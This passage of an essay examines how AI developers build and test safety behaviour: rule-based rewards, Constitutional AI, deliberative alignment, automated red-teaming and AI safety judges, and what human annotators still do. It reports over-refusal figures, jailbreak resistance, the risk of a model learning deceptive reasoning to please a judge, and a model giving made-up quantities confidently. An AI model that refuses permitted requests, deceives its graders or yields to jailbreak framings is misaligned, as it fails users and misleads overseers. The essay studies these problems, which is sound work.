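The rules greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model trained on human data was safer. On 790 unsafe requests from real ChatGPT conversations, it gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the rule-based model. Mu and colleagues call the two models' safety comparable, which seems generous. They also combine safety and over-refusal into one F1 score, on which the rule-based model gets 97.1 and the human-data model 91.7. But the model with no safety data gets 95.8, because the score weights needless refusals and unsafe answers about equally. That weighting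 may be reasonable when the request is for a rude joke, but it isn't when the request is for instructions for killing someone.

The experiment also compares the rules with only one set of human data, collected under instructions that had already failed once, so it doesn't show how well annotators could do under better instructions. A developer can use both rules and human data. When the researchers added the rules to a reward model trained on the human data, a medium-sized model's needless refusals fell by about 16 percentage points, with only a small loss of safety.

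OpenAI has used the method in its products since it launched GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had gone further in *Constitutional AI* (2022), training a model without any human judgements of harm. They wanted to see how far AI could help supervise AI, and to get rid of the evasive answers that their workers' choices had encouraged. The "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

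The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It receives a red-team prompt, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and usually complies. The researchers then tell it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and write a better one. It repeats this several times, with a principle picked at random each time, and the revised answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.

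In the next stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. These choices replace the workers' judgments in training the reward model, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was almost never evasive. If training went on too long, though, the model added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and required no new human labels.

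People still did much of the work. They had written 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and models wrote the rest. People also supplied about 135,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 8,135 to test the finished models for harmlessness.

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. Anthropic's instructions to its human red team had the same weakness.

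### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's next method teaches a model the text of the policy itself. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, describe how the company used it for its o-series, models that write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. A model receives a request along with the relevant part of the safety policy. It writes reasoning that cites the policy, then an answer.
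2. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the result several times. The researchers use the lowest score, because any single reading may miss a fault, and keep only the high-scoring results.
3. They remove the policy from the request and train the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers but cannot see the reasoning. This reduces the risk that the model learns to write deceptive reasoning to please the judge.

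People don't write any of the answers. Some requests come with a label for the right kind of response, and people supply some of these labels.

The o1 model complied with 93% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 88% for the older GPT-4o. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, o1 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.37. GPT-4o does not reason before answering, so the training data may explain only part of the improvement. In a more controlled experiment on a smaller model, using the policy in both stages of training worked better than using it in one, but the safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

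Guan and colleagues include o1's answer to a suicidal user. The answer gives the American hotline number and a link to helplines in other countries, which would have solved the problem of giving users elsewhere only an American number.

They also argue that as models become more capable, fewer people are qualified to label their answers. This argument is convincing for answers about virology, but almost anyone can tell whether a refusal is insulting.

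### What people still do

Models now write many of the red-team prompts as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, that generate prompts for training and testing. In one set of tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, to check that the model hadn't just learned one attacker's habits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also tested the model on requests from human red-teamers, but does not say how many there were or who employed them.

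Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 confirms that crowd workers still do some of this work. For tests that last a whole conversation, however, the company's policy experts write a description of a user's character, aims and tactics. An older Claude model then plays the user, which is similar to the role-play that Covalen's annotators did for whole shifts.

The experts then read transcripts for patterns that a percentage doesn't show. They noticed that the model sometimes refused something early in a conversation and relented later, and that it was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist if the user called the request a historical exercise. People must also interpret the automatic grades. Many answers about illegal drugs failed the test because they included practical details, even though they discouraged drug use. Anthropic says it keeps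 this grading strict to find more kinds of failure.

Testing for some dangers requires specialists. To test whether its Claude Mythos 5 model could help someone develop a new chemical weapon, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates use the model and three others use only the internet. The chemists were measuring the danger, not writing training examples, and outside experts graded their results. Red-teamers and participants found that the model gave made-up quantities as confidently as those it had looked up, so someone had to recalculate them to tell the difference. Few of the workers who asked Anthropic's models for bomb recipes in 2022 could have done those calculations.

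Local knowledge is also hard to automate. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested AI judges on 779 prompts and answers in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. People wrote the prompts directly in those languages, and about half the prompts required knowledge of local slang or events. The contractors who labelled them received extra pay for safety work, warnings about the content and access to mental health support, and could skip anything they found distressing. This account comes from researchers at Cohere, the AI company that organised the labelling, but it suggests such conditions are practical, at least for a small dataset. Outlier's workers say they lacked several of these protections.

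### Faster changes of policy

If a developer changes its policy on slurs, as Google's raters say Google did in 2025, its old human ratings may contradict the new policy. Under rule-based rewards, the developer can rewrite a proposition and rerun the grader the same day. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar update to a content filter that had blocked too many harmless questions. The company revised the filter's written constitution, asked internal and external experts for comments, and then developed new training data from the constitution.

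Models may also apply long rules more consistently than people. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave annotators and models the same detailed definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long. Three people disagreed about whether the user intended non-violent crime in about 30% of 392 conversations, while three models disagreed in about 8%. For harassment the figures were closer, at 4.3% and 3.8%. Berlin and Swanda think annotators fall back on intuition because the definitions are too long to keep in mind.

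In their system, people decide what a category should mean. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, another AI tool finds the ambiguous passage in the definition and drafts a correction, which a person accepts or rejects. This finds gaps in the rules efficiently, but agreement between the models doesn't show that they are right, since they may have learned similar habits in training. The researchers work at Cisco's AI security business, and they themselves examined the disagreements between people and models.

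An AI judge may not follow a new policy. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 AI judges altered definitions of safety. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. They were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

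The judges could follow the instructions, because they changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety. A developer that edits its policy may therefore keep getting judgements based on the old one, or on another company's. OpenAI's propositions may partly avoid this problem, because whether an answer contains an apology has little to do with safety, but nobody has tested that. The result is consistent with Cisco's, where the definitions mostly settled borderline cases instead of reversing what the models had learned.

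### Less exposure and less work

Annotators would have to read about 27,000 answers, many of them harmful, to rate four answers to each of OpenAI's 6,700 requests. At two minutes each, this would take nearly 900 hours, compared with about 17 hours for the 518 answers the researchers labelled. Wages for the 900 hours would be only about $18,000 at $20 an hour, so saving time is probably a better reason than saving money for OpenAI to automate the work.

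Workers benefit from seeing less disturbing material, especially in role-play, but those who still do the work, like Covalen's remaining moderators, may see a higher share of the worst cases. A company could spend part of its savings on shorter shifts and better support, though neither developer says it does.

Workers who no longer have to read this material may also lose their income, as hundreds did at Covalen for reasons still disputed. Whether they are better off depends on what other work they can find, and neither the papers nor the system cards address this.

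### Mistakes by the grader

Different raters' mistakes partly cancel out, but a single AI grader repeats the same mistakes. In the earlier formula for correlated raters, a correlation of 1 makes a thousand judgements no more informative than one. Using graders from several companies would help if they make different mistakes. They may well do so, since *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found high rates of disagreement among five models on safety data. But when the models disagree, the developer has to decide which one is right.

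In OpenAI's experiment, weaker graders led to more needless refusals. The automatic system that sorted the requests before grading could also make errors. People agreed with it on about 85% of the requests it classified as harmless, so the rules may have taught the model to comply with some requests that a person would have refused. Mu and colleagues warn that moving judgements from people to models could magnify the models' biases, and suggest combining the rules with human data.

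Rules also correct only the mistakes that someone has noticed. If a grader checks only whether an answer to a suicidal person is empathetic and offers help, it could easily approve one that gives the American hotline to a user in another country. To catch this, someone has to think to add a check that the number works where the user lives.

### Fewer people outside the company

A worker in Kenya or the Philippines might have seen the problem with the hotline immediately. In the rule-based experiment, OpenAI's own researchers wrote the propositions, labelled the 518 answers and rated the finished models. They knew the policy better than any contractor, but the people who write a policy are not the most likely to notice what it leaves out. Anthropic hires outside companies to attack its finished models, which is useful but happens late in the process.

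Workers have also been an important source of public information. Raters told the Guardian about Google's new rule on slurs, and Outlier's guide to writing harmful prompts reached the press. As models do more of this work, fewer people outside a company will know its rules.

Written rules could make up for some of this loss. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read a short list of principles, but nobody can work out what a model learns from tens of thousands of preference comparisons. They also warn that automation may obscure how decisions are made. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution and OpenAI publishes a general specification for its models' behaviour, but the detailed policies that their graders apply are mostly private. OpenAI did release the propositions from its 2024 experiment, but noted that the policy behind them was only an example. If it published the propositions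 it uses in its products, a suicide prevention worker in any country could check them for mistakes without reading a single harmful conversation.
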